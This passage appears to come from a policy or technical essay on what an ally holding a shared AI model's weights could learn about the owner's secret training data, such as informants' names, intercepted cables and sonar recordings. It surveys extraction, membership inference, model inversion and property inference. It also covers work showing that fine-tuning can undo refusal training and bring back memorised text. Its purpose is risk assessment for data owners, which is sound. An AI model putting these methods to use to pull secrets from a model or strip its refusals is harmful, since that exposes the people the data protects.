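Much of the disagreement may therefore come down to whether the model had to produce the secret during training and what the attacker already has. A wants its model to draft assessments as its analysts do, so if A trains it on the full text of the reports, the model learns to write informants' names too. As an ally, B is unusually well placed to extract those names, because A may have sent it some of the same reports with the source's name blacked out. Szep and colleagues assume an attacker of this kind, who holds anonymised versions of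 the records and uses the model to fill in the gaps.

### What a rate means for 100,000 reports

Suppose each of A's reports contains one secret that occurs nowhere else, and B holds the text leading up to it. The experiments would then imply these totals:

| Experiment | Recovery rate for secrets that occur once | Secrets recovered from 100,000 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Planted addresses and phone numbers, common settings | 0 to 0.8% | 0 to 800 |
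| The same, settings chosen for usefulness | 0.3 to 29.8% | 300 to 29,800 |
| Phone numbers in Enron emails | 33.5 to 44.8% | 33,500 to 44,800 |

These figures are only illustrative, because A's model is far larger than any in the table and B will not have the preceding text for every secret. Even the zero offers limited reassurance, because Noor and colleagues tested only 200 secrets that occurred once. If A did the same and recovered none, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, or about 1,500 reports, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show with the same confidence that fewer than ten of the 100,000 reports are exposed, A would have to test about 30,000 of them and recover none.

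Even if each report appears only once in the training data, the facts in it often appear in other reports too. If the reports named 500 informants, 400 of them in one report each and 100 in ten reports each, B would recover about 3 of the 400 and 88 of the 100 at the rates for the leakiest model under common settings. That is 18 per cent overall, but almost all the recovered names would belong to people who report often, who are probably A's best sources. This calculation assumes that a name mentioned in ten different reports is as easy to extract as one in ten copies of the same text. The hospital study gives some reason to doubt that, so 88 may be too high.

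A model that leaks little on average can still reveal a particular person's data. In Maricato's experiment, standard membership tests on the same family of models, averaged over many documents, did no better than a classifier that used only the text and not the model. Yet the largest model reproduced the exact address or number from 83 of the 500 documents. The rate was 12.1 per cent for documents in ordinary prose and 35.8 per cent for code and configuration files.

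A also cannot easily identify the vulnerable reports and delete them. Noor and colleagues tested whether three common memorisation scores predicted which secrets could be extracted. The results ranged from 0.54 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because A has the original reports, it could instead try to extract each one from its own model. This would confirm some leaks, but B's prompts may still extract reports that A's prompts did not.

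### When the recipient trains the model further

A might fine-tune the model on its reports and then train it to refuse to quote them. This could help against a partner with black-box access, but a partner that holds the weights can train the model again. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that further training can bring back text that such refusals had hidden.

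Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 on novels, then tested them on other books that were probably in their original training data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o copied no more than 26 consecutive words from any of the 81 test books. After fine-tuning, the longest copied passage from any of the three models was more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led to copying from more than 30 unrelated authors.

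The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published the model both before and after training it to follow instructions. The measure is the share of a book's words that fall within matching runs of five words or more. The original version reached 92 per cent and copied up to 2,680 words at a stretch. Training it to follow instructions cut the share to between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent, depending on the book, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent.

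Cooper disputes the percentages. A match of five words in a row is far shorter than the usual 37, and the test prompts contained plot summaries that supplied names, events and some of the wording, so a capable model could match short phrases without having memorised them. Liu and colleagues report a control that scored each book against text generated for an unrelated book, which gave an average of 11 per cent. This doesn't answer the objection, because the prompts for an unrelated book don't reveal the plot of the book being tested. Cooper proposes running the whole procedure on books published after the models were trained, which would answer it.

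Cooper still accepts the long passages as real extraction and says it is well established that fine-tuning can bring out text from earlier training. These passages are unevenly spread, however. In the tests on unrelated authors, matches of at least 50 words made up only 5.6 per cent of the words counted as copied, but with GPT-4o they covered 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

The result means that A cannot rely on refusals to protect a secret that is in the weights. B might expose the secret without intending an attack, by fine-tuning the model on its own intelligence reports to make it more useful. The AUKUS partners plan to retrain each other's models for the same purpose. In Liu's experiments, the effect was strong when the new training text was real literature and weak when it was machine-written stories, which suggests that text resembling the original training data works best.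 B's reports would probably resemble A's. However, the models reproduced popular books most fully, and those had probably appeared many times in their training data. The experiments did not test whether a model would also reproduce a report that appeared only once.

Later training by A does not reliably remove memorised data either. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* cites a 2024 study in which data memorised during fine-tuning mostly persisted through further training on human feedback.

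### Telling a memory from an invention

Defenders of sharing can reply that B doesn't have the original data to check the model's answers against. A language model will complete "our contact at the plant is" with some name whether or not it memorised one. This is a fair point about careless use of a model. Even in Al Sahili's benchmark of easily extracted passages, about half of the top-ranked continuations were wrong.

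But the model's own probabilities help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In the Enron experiment, the model gave a correct phone number a higher probability than an incorrect one about 91 per cent of the time. In the benchmark, the best single filtering method could accept about 41 per cent of the correct continuations and only 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If half of 1,000 answers were correct, B would keep about 205 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, so nearly nine in ten of those it kept would be correct.

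The objection is much stronger when leaks are rare. Suppose only 0.8 per cent of 100,000 answers are correct and the same filter works equally well. B would keep about 330 real secrets and 4,960 false ones, so only 6 per cent of its list would be genuine. An intelligence service might still want such a list, since it can check the names against travel records, intercepted calls or its own files.

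B can also do better than a single filter. If A started from a public model, B can download the original and look for names that became much more probable after A's training. Long answers are easier to judge than names, because a high-probability 50-token passage is very unlikely to be made up. Cooper and colleagues make this point against the old comparison of a language model to a monkey at a typewriter. They argue that a passage should be judged by how many attempts it takes to generate, compared with similar text that the model never trained on.

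Nor does B have to wait for the model to produce the name. Suppose it already suspects that the informant is one of 1,024 people at the plant. With the weights, it can calculate the probability of every name on the staff list and rank them, which takes 1,024 calculations where sampling might take millions of attempts. Savine's thesis describes a measure of this risk, called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

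If the real informant ranks first, the exposure is 10 bits and B's top suspect is the right one. If the informant ranks 32nd, the exposure is 5 bits, and B has cut its list of suspects from 1,024 people to 32 without extracting anything. An audit that counts only the secrets a model writes out would miss this leak.

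## Membership inference: telling whether a record was used

An ally that already holds a record can test A's model to find out whether A trained on it. This can work even if the model never reproduces any of the record, so a model can pass every extraction test and still fail premise 3, that B cannot infer other secrets from the weights. In published experiments, these tests are weak when the model trained on the record once among billions of words, but they can be nearly perfect when the model was fine-tuned on a small collection. A's language model lies between these extremes.

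### When membership is a secret

If B obtains a foreign ministry's cable from an informant and finds that it was in the training set, B may learn that A intercepted it. Membership can also expose a supplier. Suppose government C gave B a recording of a submarine. If B finds that the same recording was used to train A's sonar classifier, B learns that A has a recording of this vessel, and that C probably supplies A as well.

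Researchers usually take their examples from medicine. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, point out that reliably identifying even a few people in a sensitive medical dataset violates their privacy. If everyone in the dataset has a certain disease, knowing that someone is in it reveals that they have the disease.

B often gains nothing by confirming that A trained on a particular record, such as a newspaper article or a report that B itself sent to A. A negative answer can be informative, depending on how A chose its data. If A is known to have trained on everything it held about a ministry, and the ministry finds that none of its cables were used, it has reason to think that its channel is secure.

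### How the test works

The simplest test measures the model's loss on the record, since training lowers the loss on training examples. But some records are easier to predict than others. A routine weather report gets a low loss from a model that never trained on it, while a garbled intercept may get a high loss from a model that did. According to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025), tests that ignore this difference in difficulty cannot reliably tell easy records the model never trained on from hard records it did.

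Carlini and colleagues therefore compare two hypotheses about each record: that the developer trained the model with it, or without it. In their likelihood-ratio test, the tester trains many reference models on data similar to the target's, half of them with the record and half without. Each reference model gives the record a score, which is its confidence p in the right answer, rescaled as log(p/(1−p)). The tester fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the rest, then sees where the target model's own score falls:

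Λ = p(score | trained with the record) / p(score | trained without the record)

Suppose the scores average 4 with the record and 2 without it, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores 4.5, Λ is about 20, so that score is about 20 times as likely if the developer used the record. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other test based on the same score catches more members for a given rate of false alarms, provided the tester knows both curves exactly.

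If the tester trains models with the candidate record, they must train new ones for each new batch of candidates. Carlini's team also tried a version that needs less computing because it uses only models trained without the record, which the tester can prepare in advance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this version caught at most a fifth fewer members. The test also worked just as well when the reference models' training data did not overlap with the target's. An ally that watches the same countries as A might therefore be able to train the reference models on its own reports.

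### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers usually report the share of members a test catches (the true-positive rate) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent. Carlini and colleagues explain why with two imaginary tests. One identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can reliably reveal whether any particular person's record was used.

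The simple loss test behaves much like the second. On an image classifier, it was right about 60 per cent of the time overall but caught no members at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Of the 1 per cent of images with the lowest loss, which it rated the likeliest members, only 48 per cent were members. Of the 1 per cent with the highest loss, none were. Carlini and colleagues call the test practically useless for finding members, but the ministry checking its channel would want a test that reliably rules out membership, as this one did for the high-loss images. The likelihood-ratio test caught 8.4 per cent of members at the same false-positive rate, and 27.6 per cent on a harder image task with 100 classes.

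How far B can trust a positive result also depends on how many of its candidates are likely to be members. If a share π of them are, the chance that a flagged record really is a member is

confidence = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose a test catches 5 per cent of members at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate, and B runs it on 10,000 messages. If A trained on 100 of them, the test flags 5 of those and about 10 of the other 9,900, so B can be only about 34 per cent confident in each result. If A trained on 5,000 of them, the test flags 250 members and 5 non-members, and B's confidence is about 98 per cent.

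A positive result multiplies the odds that the message was in the training data by 50, the ratio of the test's true-positive rate to its false-positive rate, whatever B believed beforehand. A stranger testing random messages would learn little, but an ally that works on the same targets and has already narrowed its list to messages A could plausibly have intercepted would learn much more.

### Flawed benchmarks for large language models

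Flawed evaluations made several published tests seem to work well on large language models. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so researchers had to guess which texts were members. They might treat Wikipedia articles from before a model's training ended as members and later articles as non-members. A test can then score well just by telling old articles from new ones. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that simple classifiers separated the two groups better than the published tests, without using the model at all. This held even for datasets whose designers had tried to remove such differences.

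*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, by Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), shows how much the measured success of a test can depend on the choice of texts. Their test gives a model the first half of a document, samples 50 continuations and measures how much of the real second half appears in them. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member (0.5 is chance). With GPT-4, the AUC was 0.84 when the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles from after March 2024. It was 0.57 when the members and non-members were old and new versions of the same articles. Part of this drop may be due to wording that the new versions keep from the old ones, which GPT-4 may also have memorised. On this harder set, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.64 across all the models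 they tried.

One remedy is to repeat the test on a model that never trained on any of the candidates. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this control for models that make predictions from tables of data. Any success against this "blind" model must come from differences between the two groups of records, so only the extra success against the real target counts as evidence that records were used. When A audits its language model, it could use the public model from before fine-tuning as the blind model.

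### Controlled experiments with large training sets

To rule out such differences, researchers can decide at random which texts a model trains on. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, using the likelihood-ratio test. They trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion weights on web text and used 128 reference models for each attack. When a model trained on a normal amount of data for one pass, the AUC stayed below 0.7. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model of 140 million weights rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

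The same experiment shows that A can't rely on extraction tests to rule out membership inference. Of the 1,000 texts that the membership inference test rated most likely to be members, 713 were members. Yet extracting even the easiest of those would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

The most careful experiment so far, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026), used OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and the order in which the model processed it. The researchers reran one official training stage of 50 billion tokens and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs matched for subject area and difficulty. The institute's own model, which had processed the same data without the inserted documents, served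 as a nearly ideal reference.

The main results are for 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document of each pair inserted once. A single exposure made each token of a document about 2 per cent more probable on average, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs. The AUC was 0.767, but the test identified only 3.8 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate and 0.19 per cent at a 0.1 per cent rate. Adjusting the score for the noise in each document's result raised these figures to 8.8 and 2.9 per cent. Tests that used no reference model were close to chance.

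Results for individual documents varied widely around these averages. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of document, the original score identified 52 per cent of short posts from a question-and-answer website at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but only 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. The rate for scientific papers rose with repetition, to 14 per cent for those inserted twice, 41 per cent for those inserted four times and 79 per cent for those inserted eight times. The last few figures are rough, because each is based on about 100 pairs. After further training to make the model a helpful assistant, 89 per cent of the average effect remained.

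Even with an almost perfect reference, B might not be able to tell whether A's model was trained on a message or only on similar ones. Training on some scientific papers made other scientific papers about 4 per cent more probable per token, a larger effect than that of training on a paper itself. A model that A has trained on thousands of reports about one navy may give a high probability to any message in that navy's style, and B could wrongly conclude that A had intercepted a particular message. To avoid this, B needs similar messages that it knows A did not use.

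#### Testing many records at once

B may care more about a whole batch of messages, such as everything sent over one radio link, than about any one message. Small effects add up across a batch. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, when they used the nearly ideal reference. They needed 87 when the reference was the published model from before this training stage.

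Larger batches do not help if the comparison texts are of the wrong kind. The researchers compared 13 scientific papers, none of which the model had trained on, with posts from the question-and-answer site. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

### Small fine-tuning sets

A's situation is closer to fine-tuning a public model on a small dataset. Each record then makes up a larger share of the training data, and developers often train on it several times. B can also use the public model that A started from as a reference.

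Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, designed a test for this situation that requires no training. It considers only the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict. For each of these, it compares the probability of the correct token in the fine-tuned model with its probability in the public one, then calculates

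score = total of the rises / total of the falls

where the rises and falls are differences in log-probability. Tokens that the model predicts well tell the tester little, because their probability has little room to rise. Where the model is wrong, a training step pushes the correct token up strongly, even if another token still comes out on top.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 10,000 passages of 128 tokens, then ran a membership inference test on those passages and 10,000 others from the same source. When they adjusted every weight of the 7-billion-weight Llama-2, the test identified 98.1 per cent of the passages used in fine-tuning, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. When they used LoRA instead, it identified 4.3 per cent at the same false-positive rate.

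*(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, by Tao and Shokri (2025), describes another strong test. The test measures how much more probable a record is under the target model than under reference models, and compares the result with the same measurement on other records of that kind. With only four reference models, it identified 12.0 per cent of members at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate on GPT-2 models trained on news articles.

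The last column of this table applies the formula above to the main results for language models, assuming that 1 per cent of B's candidates are members.

| Experiment | Members caught at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Confidence in a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Banaei and colleagues: one exposure in 50 billion tokens, improved score | 2.9% | 23% |
| Carlini and colleagues: small GPT-2, 20 passes over 500,000 sentences | 1.4% | 12% |
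| Tao and Shokri: GPT-2, news articles | 12.0% | 55% |
| Ilić and colleagues: Llama-2, LoRA | 4.3% | 30% |
| Ilić and colleagues: Llama-2, all weights | 98.1% | 91% |

A's 100,000 reports of 1,000 words contain roughly 130 million tokens. That is about 100 times the size of Ilić's 10,000-passage training sets and less than 1/300 the size of the OLMo stage. Ilić and colleagues found that their test weakened only gradually as the set grew from 10,000 to 250,000 passages, but even the larger set is only a quarter the size of A's collection. A's model is also ten times as large as Llama-2, and Hayes and colleagues found that larger models are more vulnerable when the training set is fixed. It would therefore be unwise for A to expect the weak results from pretraining to apply to its own model.

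LoRA seems to reduce the risk with little computation, though the evidence is limited. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA setting, and its advantage shrank as models grew. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, it cut detection by a factor of 55 for a model with 124 million weights but only by a factor of 6 for Llama-2. Only training with differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on the success of every possible test.

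Confirming that A trained on a report is different from learning the secret inside it. Tao and Shokri found that, in synthetic texts with invented personal details, a text's overall score was only weakly related to the score of its private parts, and the private parts scored slightly lower on average. In news articles, however, people's names were among the highest-scoring types of word. An audit that gives each report a single score could therefore miss a strong trace of an informant's name among hundreds of ordinary words.

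### The sonar classifier

Image classifiers are the closest published comparison for the sonar model. Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned image models on datasets of various sizes and found that vulnerability depends on S, the number of training examples per class:

log(TPR − FPR) ≈ −½ log S + constant

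Quadrupling the number of examples per class therefore halves the test's advantage over chance. If A has 1,000 recordings of one class of submarine and 10 of another, the test's advantage would be about ten times as large for the rarer class, other things being equal. A may well have had the most trouble getting those recordings.

Extra data protects the most exposed records far less. For them, the advantage fell so slowly that halving it would take about 13 times as many examples. Tobaben and colleagues estimated how much data would match the protection of a fairly strong differential privacy guarantee at a 10 per cent false-positive rate. With two classes, they estimated 160 examples per class for the average record and about 7 million for the most exposed one. The formula also underestimated the risk for classifiers trained from scratch, which may well be how A built its sonar model.

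### Who can run the test

All these tests need the candidate record itself, which protects the sonar classifier better than the language model. Another microphone's recording of the same submarine on the same night is a different record, so B normally has nothing to test unless A or a common supplier gave it the original file. But the sender and recipient of a message both have its exact wording. The government that wrote a cable is therefore best placed to test whether A intercepted it, if that government ever gets the model's weights.

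Most of the tests also need the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which anyone holding the weights can calculate. Withholding these probabilities is only a partial defence. Hallinan and colleagues tested models whose developers had fine-tuned them on a known mixture of instruction data. Their method uses only the model's text output and reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.85, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for a test based on the loss. These figures may be too high, because the non-members came from datasets that the developers left out of the mixture.

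Changing the wording of a record weakens the test. Banaei and colleagues trained their model on the LaTeX source of some scientific papers, the code used to typeset them, and tested it with text from the PDF versions. The effect was about 35 per cent as large as with the LaTeX itself, though the estimate is imprecise. If A trains on translations or analysts' summaries of intercepted messages, testing the model with the original text will probably reveal less than if A had trained on the messages themselves.

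A government that suspects a tap on one of its lines could also write pairs of similar messages, toss a coin to decide which of each pair to send, and keep the other in a safe. The unsent messages would be ideal non-members because A could not have intercepted them. If the government later obtained A's model, it could use it to compare the sent and unsent messages, as Banaei and colleagues did. They needed 87 pairs with a public reference model when each document was a tiny part of a 50-billion-token training set, and a much smaller training set might require fewer. The method would work only if A chose to train on the messages and kept their wording.

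## Model inversion and property inference: what a model reveals without repeating a record

Even if B cannot extract a recording from A's sonar classifier or tell whether A trained on a given one, B could still learn from the classifier which submarines A has recorded and how well. Premise 3, that B cannot infer other secrets from the weights, covers these facts too. They are properties of the training set as a whole, so a search for leaked records will not find them. B can infer them by reconstructing a typical example of a class, estimating the mix of the training data, or using the model and noting where it does badly.

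### Running a classifier backwards

Training changes a model's weights until they fit the examples. Model inversion keeps the weights fixed and changes the input. The attacker picks a class, starts with a blank or random input, and calculates how a small change to each part of it would affect the model's score for that class. The whole input then moves a step in the direction that raises the score:

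new input = old input + step size × gradient of the class score

After enough steps, the model assigns the input to the class with high confidence, and the input may resemble the owner's training examples.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart recovered faces this way in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). They trained three small networks to recognise 40 people from seven photographs of each. Their attacker had a network and a person's name, but no photograph. Against the simplest network, a reconstruction took 1.4 seconds. Online workers compared the result with five photographs and either picked the person or answered that the person was absent. They were right about three-quarters of the time, compared with less than a fifth for guessing. The other two networks gave blurrier faces, which the workers identified less accurately.

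The attack also worked without the weights, but slowly. The attacker has to estimate the gradient by slightly changing each of 10,304 pixels and querying the model again, which takes about 20,000 queries a step. Reconstructing each face would have taken 50 to 80 days on the two more complex networks. Rounding the model's confidence to the nearest 0.05 was enough to make the faces unrecognisable. An owner who runs the model on its own computers can easily adopt that defence, but an ally that holds the weights can calculate the unrounded confidence itself.

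On today's much larger networks, changing an input directly tends to produce a picture that scores highly and looks like nothing in particular. Later attacks therefore add a generator, a second network that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a realistic picture. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs and searches for the z that minimises

−log P(class | G(z)) + λ × penalty for unrealistic pictures

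Here G(z) is the generated picture, P is the target model's confidence that the picture belongs to the class, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The generator provides the general look of a face, and the target model provides the features that distinguish this one. According to the 2021 paper *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, a classifier could identify 45 per cent of the faces that the best earlier attack produced. Newer attacks have reportedly exceeded 90 per cent.

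### How often the attacks succeed

The 90 per cent figures depend on how success is judged. Researchers usually train a second classifier on the same private photographs and count a success whenever it names the right person. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) instead used Google's Gemini 2.0 to compare each reconstruction with real photographs of the person. Gemini accepted 94 per cent of genuine pairs and only 4 per cent of false ones. For one standard attack on ResNet-152, a common image network, the success rate fell from 87 to 30 per cent. None of the 27 set-ups checked reached 80 per cent. A classifier can match a picture to a person it doesn't resemble, and a second classifier trained on the same photographs tends to make the same mistake.

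The attacker's background material made a large difference. In one experiment on celebrity photographs, 74 per cent of reconstructions passed Gemini's check when the generator had learned from other pictures in the same collection, and 48 per cent when it had learned from an unrelated collection of faces. In another attack, the rate fell to 2 per cent when the generator had learned from faces in works of art. An ally has good background material, because B's own navy has recordings of ships and submarines from which to build a generator for underwater sound.

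Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers who test a defence usually run the standard attack with its published settings, even when the defence interferes with those settings. Smith and colleagues changed the attack's loss function and multiplied its step size by ten. Success against an undefended ResNet-152 rose from 82 to 97 per cent, and against one well-regarded defence from 11 to 69 per cent. They scored the results with the kind of classifier that Ho and colleagues found too generous, so a person would probably recognise fewer than 97 per cent of the faces. The comparison between the two attacks is more reliable, and it shows that much of the defence's apparent protection came from a badly tuned attack.

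Several defences work by misdirecting the attacker's search. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied three that make a model highly confident about faces it has never processed. The search then stops early, on a stranger's face, because the score can hardly rise further. Dividing all the scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities softened the defended models' outputs and raised attack success from 29 to 84 per cent, without changing the models' answers. Anyone who holds the weights can do this. The defences also make a model less useful, since it wrongly matches strangers, with near certainty, to people it was trained to recognise. A sonar classifier with the same fault would confidently label an unfamiliar submarine as a familiar one.

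Zhang and colleagues recommend Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two pictures, with their labels blended to match. On one set of faces it cut the attack's success rate from 86 to 11 per cent and reduced accuracy by less than 2 points. But Smith's stronger attack raised the success rate against a Mixup model trained on another set of faces from 26 to 67 per cent. A would have to test any such defence with attacks designed to defeat it, and B's successors would have years to design better attacks.

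Models that handle both pictures and text are vulnerable too. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?*, fine-tuned four open models to answer "Who is the person in the image?" with a name, and in one test to name a dog's breed. Their attack adjusts a generated picture until the model gives the chosen answer, giving extra weight to the words that depend most on the image. Human judges accepted 53 to 61 per cent of the reconstructions as matching the private pictures. Nguyen and colleagues also reconstructed a few celebrities' faces from a model its developers had already released to the public. If A trained such a model to name secret installations in satellite photographs, an ally with the weights might use an installation's name to reconstruct roughly what it looks like.

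### A typical member or an actual record

Model inversion attacks recover a typical member of a class, because the search rewards any input that the model assigns to the class, whether or not it resembles a particular training example. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) paired each reconstructed picture with the nearest training picture. Even with the strongest existing attack, many training pictures were not paired with any reconstruction, and those that were had not necessarily been copied.

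How much a typical member of a class reveals depends on what the class represents. In face recognition, each class is a person, so a typical picture shows what that person looks like. Li and colleagues contrast this with medical diagnosis, where each class is a well-known disease and a typical picture shows roughly what a textbook does.

Submarines fall somewhere between. Recognition has long relied on characteristic patterns of frequency and modulation in the noise a vessel gives off, according to *From Signals to Evidence* (2026), so inverting the sonar classifier might yield such a pattern for each class. The navy that owns the submarines already knows these patterns, but B may not, and would then gain part of A's acoustic library, the reference collection of sounds that a navy spends years building. B would not learn when or where A made any recording. But if A has only one recording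 of a class, the typical example that inversion produces may be close to that recording. All the attacks above used pictures, and their success rates may not carry over to sound.

*From Signals to Evidence* also recommends that sonar models describe the acoustic evidence for each decision, because the crew can't check a bare label. B would learn many of the patterns from such a model's ordinary answers.

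### Estimating the make-up of the training data

Property inference means working out what share of the training data has some feature, or whether any of it does. *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones* (Ateniese, Felici and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method, and its targets included a speech recogniser whose weights revealed the accents of the people who recorded its training data.

Suppose B wants to know whether A made its submarine recordings mostly in shallow or mostly in deep water. B assembles mostly shallow and mostly deep datasets from its own recordings and trains hundreds of comparison models on each kind. It then trains another classifier, the meta-classifier, to predict from a model's weights which kind of data the model was trained on. Finally, B runs the meta-classifier on the weights of A's model. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (Suri and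 Evans, 2021) tests a version of this attack in which the attacker trains 800 models for each kind of data. Training that many models is feasible for a small sonar classifier but not for a language model with 70 billion weights.

B can also use a test that takes less computation and needs no comparison models. B runs A's classifier on some shallow-water recordings and some deep-water ones and compares its accuracy on the two. Suri and Evans found that such low-computation tests often did as well as the meta-classifier.

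They also proposed a way to express how much an attack reveals:

n = α(1 − α) / squared error of the estimate

Here α is the true share, and n is the number of randomly chosen training records the attacker would need to see to estimate α as well as the attack does. When the attack estimated the share of women in the training data of a model that judged age from hand X-rays, n was about 269. If half the patients were women, that would be an error of about 3 percentage points. For a model that detected smiles, n was only about 11, and for one that predicted income it was about 9, which correspond to errors of roughly 15 and 17 points.

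To do this, B needs a hypothesis to test and data that resembles A's. When Suri and Evans copied the designs of earlier studies, they reproduced the high accuracy those studies had reported. Accuracy dropped significantly when they made sure that attacker and owner shared no records and that the competing datasets were the same size.

#### Counting what a language model writes

An attacker can estimate a property of a language model's training data by generating many texts and counting how many have that property. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned three open models on conversations between patients and doctors. Their attacker generated 2,000 texts from each of three openings, such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", and used another model to label them. The share of female patients in these texts was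 the estimate of their share in the training data. The attack used only the models' output.

The table gives the average error for Llama 3, in percentage points. One version of the model learned to produce the whole conversation, and the other learned to produce only the doctor's reply.

| Feature | True share | Error, trained on whole conversation | Error, trained on reply only |
|---|---|---|---|
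| Female patient | 30% | 0.6 | 23.6 |
| Female patient | 50% | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Female patient | 70% | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Mental disorder | 5.1% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Digestive disorder | 12.7% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Childbirth | 10.6% | 4.6 | 7.7 |

A model fine-tuned only to write replies gets little training in generating patients, so the patients it invents are mostly like those the public model would invent. Before fine-tuning, 63 per cent of the patients Llama 3 invented were women. For models fine-tuned this way, Huang and colleagues reduced the errors to between 7 and 11 points by training about 40 comparison models on known mixtures and counting telltale words such as "ovaries". When they started the comparison models from the wrong public model, the error rose to about 20 points for two of the three mixtures. B would not have that problem if A had disclosed which public model it used.

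Of the three medical topics, the method did worst on childbirth, which the public model rarely mentioned. Huang and colleagues suspect that its developers trained it to avoid the subject. A public model that avoids discussing spies might likewise lead B to underestimate how many of A's reports rely on informants.

A wants its language model to draft whole assessments, so the model is closer to the version that learned whole conversations. B could generate 2,000 reports and count how many cite an intercepted call. If the true share were 5 per cent, sampling error would rarely exceed 1 percentage point. With many such counts, B could learn how A divides its effort between informants and intercepts, and which ministries it covers best. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes a variant, property existence inference, which tests whether the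 training data contained any examples of a certain kind. B could use it to find out whether government C supplies A at all.

Property inference matters more to governments than to individuals. According to *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), it poses no significant privacy risk, because a fact about a whole dataset can hardly expose any one person in it. That is reasonable for a hospital's patients, but for an intelligence agency such a fact can itself be secret, such as the proportion of its reports that come from intercepts.

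The available defences are weak. Suri and Evans point out that differential privacy limits what one record reveals, so it does not hide a total. Removing the sensitive field from the data doesn't work, because other features correlate with it. Huang and colleagues tried changing how randomly the model picks its words, which would fail against anyone who holds the weights. They also suggest discarding records until the mix matches some public figure, which can make the model worse. According to *QuanText* (2026), most existing defences apply to classifiers and require changes to training. It proposes protecting such proportions in the text before the owner shares it. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) argues for alignment as a defence, meaning further training that shapes how a model responds to requests. But an ally with the weights could train the model again,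 and Liu's experiments with novels showed that this can undo other effects of alignment.

### What the sonar classifier reveals in ordinary use

B can learn a good deal about A's collection without any attack. Suppose the foreign navy has four classes of submarine, which A calls Alder, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood. B's crews need to know how far to trust the classifier, so A sends its test results along with the model:

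| Class | Correct in deep water | Correct in shallow water | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 96% | 93% | None stands out |
| Birch | 94% | 61% | Alder |
| Cedar | 58% | 35% | Birch |
| Dogwood | Not on the list | Not on the list | Not applicable |

The figures are invented, but any honest report on such a model would have this form. The list of classes shows that A has probably recorded Alder, Birch and Cedar. The accuracy figures suggest that it has plenty of good Alder recordings and few of Cedar. Its model recognises Birch in the open ocean but often confuses it with Alder near the coast, so A may have no microphones in the shallow water off Birch's home port. Dogwood is missing from the list, which could mean that A has never heard one.

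The evidence for each conclusion has another possible explanation. Cedar may be hard to identify because it is quiet. A may have bought its Alder recordings from another country, or left Dogwood out on purpose. B can test some of these explanations. If B's own classifier learned to identify Cedar 90 per cent of the time from 200 recordings, the class isn't especially hard to identify, and A probably has fewer recordings or worse ones.

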